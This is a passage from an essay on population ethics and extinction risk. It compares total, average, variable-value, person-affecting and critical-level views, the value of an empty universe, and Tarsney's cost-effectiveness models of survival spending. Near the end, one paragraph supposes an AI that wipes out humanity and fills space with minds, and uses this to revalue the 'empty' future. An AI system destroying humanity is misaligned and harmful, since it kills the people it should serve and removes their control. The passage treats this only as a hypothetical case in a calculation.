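Variable-value rules are a compromise. They multiply average welfare by g(N), a function that rises with population but levels off towards a ceiling, so an extra life matters a lot when there are ten people and very little when there are 100 billion. The example in the table reaches half its ceiling at 10¹³ people. It gives the empty future a value of 0.001, the stagnant future 0.91 and the expanding future 2, and the break-even probability is about 55 per cent. If g levelled off at a far larger population, the rule would agree closely with the total view, but nobody has a principled way to choose where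 g should level off.

For large populations, these rules can favor adding miserable people, as the average view does. A rule could avoid this by giving additional good lives less value as numbers grow, while always counting bad lives in full. But then a good world can become bad merely by growing. If one life in a billion were miserable, the expanding future would contain 10¹⁵ miserable lives, while the total value of the good lives would have stopped increasing long before.

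### Neutrality about new lives

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that "we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Person-affecting views try to turn this into a rule. Greaves and Ord give formulas for two of them in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017). Presentism adds up the welfare of people who already exist when the decision is made. Necessitarianism adds up the welfare of those who will exist whatever we choose.

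In the running example, both groups consist of the ten billion people now alive, whose welfare is 1 in every future. All three futures therefore have the same value, and the two courses tie at every p. But if the risky course also raised the welfare of everyone now alive by just a thousandth, both rules would favour it even if it were certain to end in extinction.

Both rules also give no weight to the misery of people not yet born, which most supporters of neutrality find unacceptable. They prefer the procreation asymmetry, which says that adding a bad life makes the outcome worse but adding a good life makes it neither better nor worse. As Karnofsky's utilitarian pointed out, births can then make the future worse but never better, and critics conclude that extinction would be desirable.

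Mogensen thinks the critics are wrong, and his argument depends on what "neutral" means. Suppose it means that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then if the world contains one person at welfare 5, adding a second person at 5 and adding that same person at 6 would produce equally good worlds, although both worlds contain the same people and the latter is better for one of them and worse for nobody. By the same reasoning, 10¹⁴ future people at welfare 1 would be exactly as good as the same people at welfare 2.

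So neutrality has to mean that the larger world is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, nor equally good. Broome showed that this has an odd consequence. Compare three worlds:

- In the first, one person lives at 5.
- In the second, that person lives at 5 and a new person at 1.
- In the third, both live at 4.

The third is better than the second, since it has more welfare and shares it equally. The second is not worse than the first, because adding a good life is neutral. So the third is not worse than the first, even though the original person has lost a unit of welfare and the only other change is neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can offset a loss.

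Greedy neutrality undermines the argument for extinction. In the earlier example of one person at 5, adding two people at 1 is neutral. Adding the same two people at −1 and 5 would be better than adding them both at 1, since one gains more than the other loses. Adding a bad life and a good one together is therefore not worse than adding nobody. The critics assumed that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad, but anyone who accepts neutrality already has reason to reject that assumption. Broome keeps the assumption and gives up neutrality, while several of his respondents, including Wlodek Rabinowicz and Johann Frick, think it reasonable to keep neutrality and give up the assumption.

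Neutrality can also prevent a gain from making an outcome better. By an argument of the same form, if the original person's welfare rises from 5 to 6 while a new person is added at 1, the result is not better than before. A supporter of the asymmetry can resist the claim that extinction would be good, but will struggle to show that it would be bad, even by appealing to values other than welfare. In the running example, neither course is better than the other at any p, so there is no break-even probability. Unlike presentism, this view need not favour the risky course just because it slightly benefits people now alive.

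### The lives no choice can affect

The average view no longer ranks the empty and stagnant futures equally once we include the dead. Greaves and Ord point out that living standards have risen over the centuries, so further generations at today's level would raise the average over all of history. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far. If they averaged 0.5, the overall average would be 0.55 in the empty future, close to 1 in the stagnant future and close to 2 in the expanding future. That lowers p\* from 1 to about 0.69.

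Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, take this much further. Suppose Z lives will exist, with average welfare c, whatever we choose, and our choice determines a further N lives with average welfare A. The overall average is then

c + N × (A − c) / (Z + N).

The product N × (A − c) is the critical-level formula, with the average of the unaffected lives as the critical level. If Z is far larger than any N we could bring about, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the average view ranks the options as the critical-level rule does. The gaps between options also keep the same proportions, so the two rules rank gambles the same way. Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value rules behave similarly, although how large Z must be depends on how slowly g levels off.

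Z may well be enormous if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas estimate conservatively that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the past 500 million years. Most were small animals that died young, so their average welfare was probably close to zero and may have been negative. Taking it as exactly zero gives these results for the average view:

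| Unaffected lives | Average if empty | Average if stagnant | Average if expanding | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10¹³ | 0.001 | 0.91 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10²⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.02 | 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The figure of 10¹³ is the number of mammals, weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons. Including them pulls the average of the empty future down to almost zero but has little effect on the stagnant future, so extinction now looks much worse than stagnation and the average view becomes far more cautious. The result matches the variable-value rule in the first table exactly, because adding 10¹³ lives with zero welfare to an average is the same as multiplying it by N/(N + 10¹³). With 10²⁰ unaffected lives, the stagnant future barely raises the average, but the expanding future still outnumbers the animals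 and raises it to 2, so near-certain extinction becomes acceptable again. Full agreement with the total view needs something like 10²⁶ lives, a hundred times as many as the expanding future contains. Tarsney and Thomas note that the universe seems to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so distant civilisations might supply that many, though they call this entirely speculative.

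In their own example, ten billion people now alive, at welfare 1, can make a sacrifice to reduce a 50 per cent chance of losing 10¹⁷ future lives at welfare 2. If there are no unaffected lives, then on the average view they should give up 2 per cent of their welfare to cut the risk by one percentage point. With 10¹³ unaffected lives at welfare zero, the same sacrifice is worth making to cut the risk by five in a million, and with 10²⁰, by one in a billion. Someone who rejects the total view because it gives too much weight to the number of lives may therefore have to make much the same sacrifices.

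The ranking depends on the welfare of the unaffected lives, which nobody knows. If their average welfare were slightly negative, adding people with slightly bad lives would be an improvement, as long as those lives were less bad than the average. If flourishing civilisations elsewhere raised the average to 1.5, extinction here would be better than stagnation, and if they raised it to 3, even the expanding future would make things worse. Many philosophers think it absurd that the value of our survival should depend on the happiness of fish in the Devonian period or of beings in other galaxies.

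A supporter of the average view could reply that only the part of the world we can affect should count. Tarsney and Thomas answer with an example in which two people both accept that restriction. The first must create either someone at welfare 0, who dies before the second person acts, or someone at −1, who lives on afterwards. The second must then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the life at 0 has already ended, the second person ignores it and creates the single life at 6, which gives the higher average. If the person at −1 is still alive, creating three lives at 5 gives the higher average, because the −1 is then averaged over more people. The first person foresees this and creates the life at −1, since that leads to an average of 3.5 rather than 3. Both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three lives at 5, but their shared rule leads them away from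 that outcome.

Counting unaffected lives also brings back the problems that the average view was supposed to avoid. On this view, adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding any given number of excellent ones when there is a large background population at welfare zero. If the large background population is happy instead, adding many mildly good lives can be worse than adding people in misery.

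### Uncertainty about the rule itself

Since every rule has some unattractive consequence, Greaves and Ord think any honest inquirer should be unsure which is correct. One response is to act on whichever rule seems most likely. This avoids having to compare value across rules, but someone with only 10 per cent confidence in the most likely rule might choose an option that she is 90 per cent sure is much worse than another.

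Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Under this approach, we choose the option with the highest expected value, using our confidence in each rule as its probability. A rule's influence is then proportional to both how plausible we find it and how much is at stake if it is true.

Suppose we are 99 per cent confident in the variable-value rule from the table and 1 per cent confident in the total view, and the risky course has a 90 per cent chance of ending in extinction. The variable-value rule favours the safe course by 0.71, and the total view favours the risky course by 2 × 10²³. For small populations, the variable-value rule gives each unit of welfare about 10⁻¹³ units of value. If we scale the two rules to agree for those populations, the 0.71 becomes about 7 × 10¹² units of total welfare. The risky course then ranks higher when we weight each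 rule by our confidence in it, and it would do so even if our confidence in the total view were only one in 28 billion.

On the total view, adding one person with a good life but below-average welfare is worth the same amount however large the population already is. On the average and variable-value rules, the effect of the addition shrinks towards zero as the population grows, and on presentism and necessitarianism it is always zero. When the population is large enough, the total view therefore outweighs the others, however small our confidence in it. Greaves and Ord derive similar results for extinction risk and for settling other planets.

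If we also give some credence to critical-level rules, one of them may dominate instead. Suppose we divide our confidence between the total view and a critical level of 1.5, and a unit of welfare counts equally on both. We should then act as if the critical level were 1.5 times our confidence in the second rule. At even odds it is 0.75, and the stagnant future is still better than the empty one. If our confidence in the level of 1.5 is above two-thirds, the effective level exceeds 1 and extinction becomes better than stagnation. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, observes that the total view is not the only rule that raises the stakes without limit as populations grow. Rules that give bad lives more weight than good ones do so too, and they could count against an expanding future if it contained enough misery.

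Comparing value between rules is harder than this arithmetic suggests. Greaves and Ord give an example in which four people live at welfare level 50 in one world and sixteen live at level 25 in another. The average view ranks the first world higher by 25, and the total view ranks the second higher by 200. If we are equally confident in both views, the second world seems better overall, but this depends on units that the average view does not require. Multiplying all of the average view's values by a million leaves its ranking and ratios unchanged, but makes the first world better overall.

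One solution is to find cases where two rules agree, as in the calibration above, and set their units equal there. Another is to suppose that all moral theories share a single scale of value, so that we have to divide our confidence among versions of the average view that differ only in how much they take to be at stake. Greaves and Ord's result holds under any method of comparison that doesn't change with the size of the population. It doesn't cover rules that leave some outcomes incomparable, such as critical ranges and greedy neutrality, which Greaves and Ord set aside. They also have some sympathy with readers who reject the method because it lets a rule they barely believe dominate.

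Variance normalisation prevents that dominance in choices between two options. It rescales the rules so that the values each gives to a set of options have the same spread. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord favour applying it to the available options. With two options, every rule then puts an equally large difference in value between them, so we always follow the rule we are more confident in. In the example above, 99 per cent confidence in the variable-value rule would lead us to take the safe course.

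The drawback is that irrelevant options can change the answer. Suppose we have 48 per cent confidence in the total view and 52 per cent in the variable-value rule. With only the safe and risky courses available, we should choose the safe one. Adding certain extinction as a third option, which both rules rank last, changes the spreads. The total view then needs only about 46 per cent confidence to prevail, so we should switch to the risky course.

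## What an empty universe is worth

In the running example, the total view puts the empty future at zero because it adds no lives to the sum. Some population rules assign it no number. Some philosophers place it above every future with people in it, and others place it far below.

### Never inhabited or no longer inhabited

A universe that never held life contains no happiness or suffering at any time, but one that becomes empty after us still contains everyone who has lived up to now, with whatever they enjoyed, suffered and made.

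Arthur Schopenhauer, whom Mogensen quotes, thought it would have been much better if the sun had produced no more life on Earth than on the moon. Knutsson (2016) argues that an empty world could be better than a populated one, and separates claims about the past, the present and the future because we can affect only the future. Parfit was only "weakly inclined" to believe that the past had been worth it, but he thought that what matters most now is to avoid ending human history.

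Suppose that the 10¹¹ or so people who have died had an average welfare of −0.5. On the total view, a universe that ends with the people now alive has a total of −4 × 10¹⁰, which is worse than a universe that never held life. But the welfare of the dead adds the same amount to all three futures, so p\* doesn't change. We can't use the empty future's negative total to evaluate extinction unless we also know the totals of the other futures on the same scale.

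### Zero, undefined or incomparable

On the total view, a universe that never held life is exactly as good as one full of people with neutral lives, or one in which 10²⁴ people live at welfare 10 and another 10²⁴ at −10. Many people would prefer an empty universe to one with so much misery, however much happiness came with it. They must either reject the total view or say that the miserable lives are worse than −10.

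The average view divides total welfare by the number of people, so the value of an empty universe is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Someone who holds this view can't say whether our universe is better than one that never held life unless she decides on a value for the lifeless one. This doesn't affect decisions about extinction, because people have already lived, so there is an average even if no one else ever lives. The variable-value rule used earlier gives an empty universe a value of zero, because it amounts to dividing total welfare by N + 10¹³, where N is the number of people.

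Greedy neutrality implies that an empty universe is incomparable with any universe of good lives, which is why that view gave no break-even probability. Its supporters can still say that an empty universe is better than one of pure misery.

Greaves's contrast between dismissive and serious attitudes to extinction fits into a broader classification. The "equivalence" view is dismissive, since it holds that extinction is bad only because of any suffering and early deaths involved. On this view, extinction would not be bad if it happened because people everywhere freely stopped having children. On a "further-loss" view, the absence of later people is also a loss, or leads to other losses. On a "pro-extinctionist" view, the state after extinction is better than our continued existence, though most people who hold this view condemn killing to bring it about. Nobody dies early in the running example,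 so there is nothing bad about the empty future on the equivalence view. It is worse than the futures with people on the further-loss view and better than them on the pro-extinctionist view.

### The case for emptiness

The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that being born is always a harm. For people who exist, he says, pain is bad and pleasure is good. For people who never exist, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Existing therefore has a disadvantage compared with never existing, and no advantage to offset it. Since every life contains some pain, Benatar concludes that it would be better if there were no more people, and no more conscious life of any kind.

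Mogensen disputes Benatar's conclusion without challenging the asymmetry. Suppose a man's life has two periods, a blissful one with a welfare level of 5 and a mildly unpleasant one at −1. By Benatar's reasoning, this life is worse than never existing, because the bliss can't make up for the pain. Benatar also says that a life with no pain at all, such as one with a mild pleasure of 1 in each period, is no worse than never existing. But the life at 5 and −1 seems better than the life at 1 and 1, since it has much more pleasure and only a little pain. If so, it can't be worse than never existing. To avoid this result, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever better to accept some pain for the sake of greater happiness later, which is hard to believe.

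Like the earlier argument from neutrality to extinction, Benatar's argument assumes that something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad. His claims about pain and pleasure may still be true, but they don't establish that an empty universe is better.

Knutsson surveys several routes to that conclusion that don't depend on Benatar. The most ambitious is the view that no world, however happy its people, could be better than an empty one. The philosopher Christoph Fehige holds this view, which he calls antifrustrationism. Lukas Gloor's "tranquilism" has a similar implication if only experiences matter, because it treats any experience free from problems as already perfect, so bliss is no improvement on dreamless sleep. Combined with the claim that any suffering makes a world worse, either view implies that a galaxy of joyful people in which one person has a headache is worse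 than no people at all. Most people would treat this as a reason to reject the premises.

A less sweeping claim is that a world could in principle be better than an empty one, but that nothing can make up for some evils. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius gave the example of a child slowly tormented to death. He couldn't see how any amount of beauty or of other people's happiness could counterbalance it. Brian Tomasik suggests a test based on consent, under which nothing can outweigh suffering if the victim, while enduring it, would not agree to continue for any later reward. Such horrors will almost certainly happen again if humanity survives, so on these views the future will almost certainly be worse than an empty one.

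The total view with two scores for each life, described earlier, implies nearly the opposite. Mogensen gives an empty universe a score of zero for both higher goods and lower pleasures, so adding even one life with some of the higher goods makes the universe better, no matter how many mildly unpleasant lives come with it. He applies this to broiler chickens, of which American farms produced almost nine billion in 2007. Some researchers who have reviewed the chickens' conditions think their lives are at worst slightly worse than nothing, while others strongly deny this. If their lives are only slightly worse than nothing, the best human lives could justify any number of them. Refusing to let small goods add up can therefore support survival as easily as extinction, though this doesn't answer Hedenius, whose examples concern the worst suffering there is.

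Knutsson thinks the future is worse in expectation than an empty universe, because if humanity survives, a tyrannical world government or economic competition, for example, could lead to outcomes far worse than emptiness. He advocates only peaceful responses, and would put money and effort into preventing extreme suffering instead of ensuring that humanity survives.

Parfit argued that we need to know only that the future as a whole might be good, not that it will be, since our descendants can decide whether to carry on, and some may willingly bear hard lives for the sake of those who come later. Knutsson answers that many children will die in terrible ways before they can form any view about making such a sacrifice. He adds that people with minority views have little reason to expect later generations to act on those views. His main reply is that every extra period of survival gives someone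 another chance to cause an irreversible disaster.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the value of letting our descendants decide whether to settle space. If the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9 in arbitrary units, they estimate that this option is worth about 0.07. The figure is small because the worst futures are likely to be run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not use the option well. This supports Knutsson against Parfit. But survival increases the chance of a future far better than anything so far, as well as the chance of a very bad one, and Knutsson estimates neither. His conclusion is therefore much easier to accept for someone who already gives suffering extra weight.

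If every life in both populated futures counted as −1, the stagnant future would be worth −10¹⁴, the expanding one −10²⁴ and the empty one 0. The risky course would then be better only if its chance of extinction were above 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. When the lives were counted as good, the threshold was the same, but the risky course was better below it.

### How far down the empty future would have to go

Suppose instead that later lives are good and each counts as 1, but that an empty universe is itself bad. We keep the value of the stagnant future at 10¹⁴ and that of the expanding future at 10²⁴, and change only the value of the empty future.

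| Value of the empty future, in lives | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | Above 1 (the risky course is always better) |
| 0 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ |
| −10¹⁴ | 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| −10²² | 99 per cent |
| −10²⁴ | 50 per cent |
| −10²⁶ | 1 per cent |

At −10²⁴ the calculation is

p\* = (10²⁴ − 10¹⁴) / (10²⁴ + 10²⁴) ≈ 0.5.

The empty future is now as far below zero as the expanding future is above it, and the stagnant future lies almost exactly halfway between them. Someone who calls extinction "infinitely worse than a few lost lives" may have a value of −10¹⁴ in mind, which hardly changes the answer even though it sounds enormous. For the risky course to look reckless at a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the empty future would have to be worth about −10²⁵.

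To defend a figure of this size, one must argue either that humanity's survival has a value of its own, on top of the value of each life, or that the universe after us would contain something terrible rather than be empty.

### Losses other than missing lives

Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, denies that extinction is bad in itself. Most of us would choose extinction now over a million years of lives not worth living, and he argues that non-existence has no features of its own that could make it bad. On his view, extinction is bad because of any harm to people alive at the time and because history would have contained more good without it. Large enough gains for people now alive could therefore make up for it. On the total view, those gains would have to be enormous. Each of the ten billion people in the running example would need another 10,000 units of welfare to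 make the empty future as good as the stagnant one, and 2 × 10¹⁴ to match the expanding one.

In work from 2017 that Mogensen discusses, the philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that responding rightly to something valuable includes caring whether it continues to exist. We would not let a great painting burn merely because someone offered to paint two others. This view explains why people can want humanity to go on indefinitely without wanting the largest possible population.

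If humanity's survival were all that mattered in comparing these futures, the stagnant and expanding futures would be equally good and the empty one would be worse than both. The break-even probability would be zero, so no chance of extinction, however small, would be worth accepting for the sake of growth. If we count lives as well, giving survival a value of F has the same effect as valuing the empty future at −F. Frick's argument lowers p\* to 50 per cent only if humanity's existence is worth as much as 10²⁴ lives, and no figure for that value follows from the argument.

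Mogensen questions whether this value can support the case for survival. Frick combines it with neutrality about new lives, and greedy neutrality can cancel out gains of any kind, including this one. Frick also relies on an attitude, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, that is appropriate only to things that are valuable on the whole. Cohen would not preserve an unjust institution just for its good features, and humanity has a record of atrocities and of indifference to them. Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that, after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy.

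The same attitude gives us reason to protect other species, but people are destroying them. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, amphibians and reptiles have died out at least as fast as species did in the five great mass extinctions. This suggests that we can't add the same F to every future in which people survive, since humanity's final value may depend on how people behave. It doesn't show that humanity lacks final value.

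Achievements in art and science are another possible loss, but it is hard to say how to combine their value. Thomas Hurka, a philosopher who defends the value of excellence, argues that taking the average is more plausible for achievements than for welfare. Mogensen illustrates this with Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had given up film for winemaking in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. By the same reasoning, a million years of mediocrity could lower the average set by earlier generations. A stagnant future would then be worse than an empty one in this respect, even if everyone in it were content.

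Equality can also count in favour of extinction. If inequality is bad and we measure it by adding up the difference in welfare between every pair of people, more births almost always increase it. In the expanding future, each of the 10¹⁰ people now alive is one unit worse off than each of 10²⁴ later people, so the differences add up to 10³⁴. That future's total welfare is only 2 × 10²⁴. The expanding future is therefore worse than the empty one unless a unit of inequality counts for less than two ten-billionths of a unit of welfare. Egalitarians can avoid this conclusion by using a measure that adjusts for population size, such as the Gini coefficient, or by treating each pair of equally well-off people as a positive good, as Gustaf Arrhenius proposes.

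Samuel Scheffler gives a reason that concerns people alive now. Much of what we do, from medical research to teaching and bringing up children, depends on the assumption that others will come after us. Da Silva summarises Scheffler's point as the claim that extinction undermines our ability to value things, and so destroys some of the good in the present as well as the future. Suppose that learning of humanity's coming end would halve everyone's welfare in the running example. On the total view, this loss of 5 × 10⁹ makes almost no difference. But consider a presentist, who counts only people now alive. If the risky course made all of them a thousandth better off, she would accept certain extinction without this loss, but only about a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction with it. The result depends on people finding out in time, and Da Silva points out that extinction need not always involve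 losses of this kind.

### What people seem to care about

Surveys suggest that these added losses matter to many people. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the neutral midpoint, yet 78 per cent thought human extinction would be bad. Rating extinction as worse had a correlation of 0.51 with expecting a better future, but only 0.22 with believing that adding happy people improves the world. When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, the reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. These answers fit Frick's and Scheffler's views at least as well as the view that extinction is bad because of the number of lives that would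 never exist.

Schubert and colleagues' experiments on Parfit's three outcomes involved 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. The researchers randomly assigned the British and American participants to one of five versions of the question. Four have come up already: the plain question and the versions about long-term consequences, an excellent future and infertility. Only about a fifth of those asked the plain question answered that the step to extinction was the greater one.

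In the fifth version, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and 44 per cent of participants in Britain and 35 per cent in the United States judged the step to extinction to be greater. Schubert and colleagues think people feel less strongly for individual zebras, which leaves them freer to consider what the loss of the whole species means. People may also be used to thinking of an animal species as something to conserve, while rarely thinking of their own that way.

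The students saw only the plain question and the excellent future, and 37 and 77 per cent of them, respectively, saw extinction as uniquely bad. Among 71 other participants, who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, the shares were 86 and 95 per cent, so most held this view without any prompting. This group had chosen to work on or support the cause, so their agreement with Parfit is hardly independent evidence that he was right.

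The percentages also leave out anyone who did not rank no catastrophe best and extinction worst. This excluded 44 of the 257 Britons and 34 of the 99 Oxford students who saw the plain question. Some of them may have preferred an empty world to one in which a fifth of humanity struggles on, and that comparison matters most for deciding where to rank the empty future.

### Would the universe stay empty?

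So far we have left animals and other minds out of the empty future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that for every human there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and ten billion insects and spiders. For a population of ten billion, that makes about 10¹⁴ wild vertebrates alive at any moment, as many as all the later human lives in the stagnant future.

Animals live alongside people in the stagnant future too, so only the difference in their numbers and welfare affects the comparison. Humanity has mostly reduced wild populations. Mogensen cites an average fall of 28 per cent in land vertebrate numbers over about forty years. Many animals would probably become more numerous without us, and whether that would be good or bad depends on whether their lives are good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the animals' average welfare may well be negative, but consider the question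 very uncertain.

Other beings might also settle space if humanity does not. The Earth will stay habitable long enough for another species to develop technology and do so. Aliens might settle our part of the universe, or an artificial intelligence that had wiped us out might settle it in pursuit of goals unrelated to ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that we should expect to like the results less than a human future. The values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend partly on human culture and brain structure, so our descendants are more likely to share them than other beings are.

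The possibility that others would settle space if we died out affects pessimists more than optimists. Suppose a pessimist values human settlement at −10 and settlement by others at −20, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that others would replace us. Extinction then has an expected value of −6, so preventing it makes things worse by 4 rather than 10. If the chance of replacement were above 50 per cent, she would want humanity to survive. For an optimist who values human settlement at 10 and settlement by others at 5, a 30 per cent chance of replacement reduces the benefit of survival only from 10 to 8.5.

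Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that the universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve, although they call this highly speculative. They conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is probably close to neutral even for someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering. Their conclusion depends on rough guesses about alien values, and a reader who doubts that humans would treat other minds any better than aliens would has less reason to accept it.

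In the running example, the "empty" future could have almost any value if machines succeeded us. If an AI destroyed humanity and filled the territory of the expanding future with 10²⁴ minds, each as badly off as our descendants would have been well off, that future would have a value of −10²⁴ and p\* would be about 0.5. If the minds felt nothing, p\* would return to almost 1. If their lives were as good as those of our descendants, the risky course would lead to something much better than stagnation whether or not humanity survived. A pandemic that left only animals behind would have quite different results, so it matters which kind of extinction the risky course might cause.

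Aliens would make much less difference to p\*, because they might settle space whether humanity died out or stayed at home. If they filled the territory with lives half as good as ours in both cases, they would add the same value to the empty and stagnant futures, and the break-even probability would fall only from 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

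## Comparing stagnant with expanding futures

The three futures in the running example each stand for a large class of possibilities. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, sort the paths civilisation could take into four groups:

- On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is into the distant future.
- On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do it serious harm.
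- On a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a different course.
- On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth.

The groups overlap, since a breakthrough could lead to either catastrophe or expansion. Baum and colleagues think a status quo trajectory is unlikely to last, partly because small trends in the economy, technology and the environment add up to large changes over centuries. On this view a stagnant future would be unusual, because it requires both population and welfare to stay near today's levels for a million years.

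### Stagnation as a catastrophe

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right. His 2002 definition covers anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Sittler (2018) discusses this definition in *The expected value of the long-term future* and takes it to include a failure to settle space. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that, by this reasoning, even a peaceful and ecologically balanced paradise on Earth lasting hundreds of millions of years would be a catastrophe.

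We can use the break-even probability, p\*, to test whether a theory of value supports Bostrom's claim. p\* equals the loss from stagnation divided by the loss from extinction, both measured against the expanding future, so a p\* of 0.9 means that stagnation is 90 per cent as great a loss as extinction. If we assign the empty future zero value, permanent stagnation destroys most of the future's value whenever p\* is above one half.

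On the total view, the losses from stagnation and extinction in the running example differ by no more than one part in 20 billion. On the variable-value rule used earlier, stagnation is 55 per cent as great a loss as extinction, and if only humanity's survival matters, it is no loss at all. Bostrom's claim therefore holds only if value keeps rising as population and welfare grow well beyond today's levels. The stagnation must also be permanent, since a long pause before expansion would remove only a small share of the total.

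### How value builds up

For each century, Sittler's model multiplies the chance that humanity survives to see it by the number of people alive and the average value of their lives. The value of the future is the sum of these products over all centuries.

If population and quality of life stay constant, a future that lasts twice as long is worth twice as much. Physics rules out exponential growth in the long run, so the best we can hope for is to expand outwards at a steady speed. The settled region would then be a sphere whose volume rises with the cube of time, and total value would rise with the fourth power of time. A future twice as long would be worth 16 times as much, and half of its value would arrive in the last 16 per cent of its duration.

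Value could also level off. If people spread to new stars but each century's value has a ceiling, an expanding future eventually adds a constant amount every century, like a stagnant one, but the amount is larger. If the ceiling instead applies to the total value of all centuries, later centuries add almost nothing.

### Tarsney's two models

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) quantifies the difference between constant and cubic growth by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to reduce the risk that humanity fails to survive the next thousand years.

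To estimate what the second option achieves, Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked on survival for a thousand years, the chance of success would rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours of work available, so its proportional share of that increase is a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He deliberately uses an estimate he considers far too pessimistic, to test whether the case for survival holds up under unfavourable assumptions.

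The benefit lasts only until a later event makes it irrelevant. This could be another catastrophe that would have ended humanity anyway, or the arrival of another civilisation that would have filled the gap left by our extinction. If such events occur at a constant yearly rate r, as Tarsney assumes, the chance that the benefit lasts at least t years is e⁻ʳᵗ.

In the steady-state model, humanity stays in the solar system and produces six billion years of healthy life annually, for at most 500 million years. In the cubic-growth model, humanity also begins to settle other stars a thousand years from now, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people. The Milky Way has about 200 billion stars, but stars are much sparser beyond it, so growth slows after about 1.3 million years.

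The table gives Tarsney's results as multiples of the good done by the public health grant. The last column is calculated from these results, with the steady state as the stagnant future and cubic growth as the expanding one.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Steady state | Cubic growth | Implied p\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 | 0.97 |
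| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 | 0.99996 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

With cubic growth, spending on survival does more good than spending on public health if r is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. In the steady state, r has to be below about 1 in 80 million a year. Tarsney calls this second threshold extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could exceed it by itself.

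The last column shows that, even on the total view, the loss from stagnation depends on how long civilisation is expected to last. At a rate of 1 in 100 a year, humanity would probably be gone before it had settled many stars. Stagnation then loses almost no value, and even a 4 per cent chance of extinction is too great a risk to accept for the chance to expand. At 1 in 10,000, the result is nearly the same as in the running example.

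We don't know which model is right, so we should weight each by its probability. If r is one in a million in both models, survival spending beats public health as long as the chance of expansion is above about one in 48 million. With a 1 per cent chance of expansion, the survival grant does 470,000 times as much good as the health grant, and all but one part in 40 million of that comes from the scenario in which humanity settles space. Ignoring that 1 per cent chance would make the health grant the better choice. At higher values of r, the chance of expansion has to be larger for survival spending to win, about one in 33,000 if r is 1 in 100,000 and about 30 per cent if r is 1 in 10,000.

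This dependence on expansion comes partly from Tarsney's deliberately low estimate of what the money can do. He also cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion would cut extinction risk by one percentage point. A million dollars would then reduce the risk by 10⁻⁷, five million times as much as on Tarsney's estimate. At that price, survival spending is the better choice in the steady state whenever r is below about 6 in 100 a year, and Tarsney doubts that r could be as high as 1 in 100. He warns against taking these figures too seriously. Still, they show that the case for survival spending depends on expansion into space or a very safe future only if one is pessimistic about how much the money can reduce risk.

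### Arriving sooner or rising higher

Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* offers a way to compare expansion with other improvements. Ord draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the value of any change is the area between the old curve and the new one. He distinguishes four idealised changes. An advancement brings progress forward by a fixed amount of time, and a speed-up makes it permanently faster. A gain adds a constant amount to the curve, and an enhancement multiplies its height.

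Suppose humanity's value rises steadily from 1 a year now to 100 a year in a thousand years, when humanity ends. The total value over those thousand years is 50,500.

| Change | Effect if the end date stays fixed | Effect if the end comes at the same stage of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | +99 | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1 per cent | +495 | −500 |
| Gain of 1 a year | +1,000 | Not affected by this question |
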